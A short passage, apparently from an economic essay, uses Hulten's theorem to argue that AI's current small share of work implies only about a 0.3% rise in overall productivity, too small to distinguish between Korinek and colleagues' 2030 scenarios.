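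People use AI for so little of their work that one would also expect its effect to be small. If they use it for 1.4% of all work and it makes that work 35% to 57% more productive, Hulten's theorem implies that the economy's overall productivity rises by roughly 0.3%, which would be very hard to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations. Such a small gain doesn't favour any of the scenarios for 2030, because almost all of the difference between them in Korinek and colleagues' calculations appears after 2027. Even the extreme scenario would look much like this at the end of 2026.
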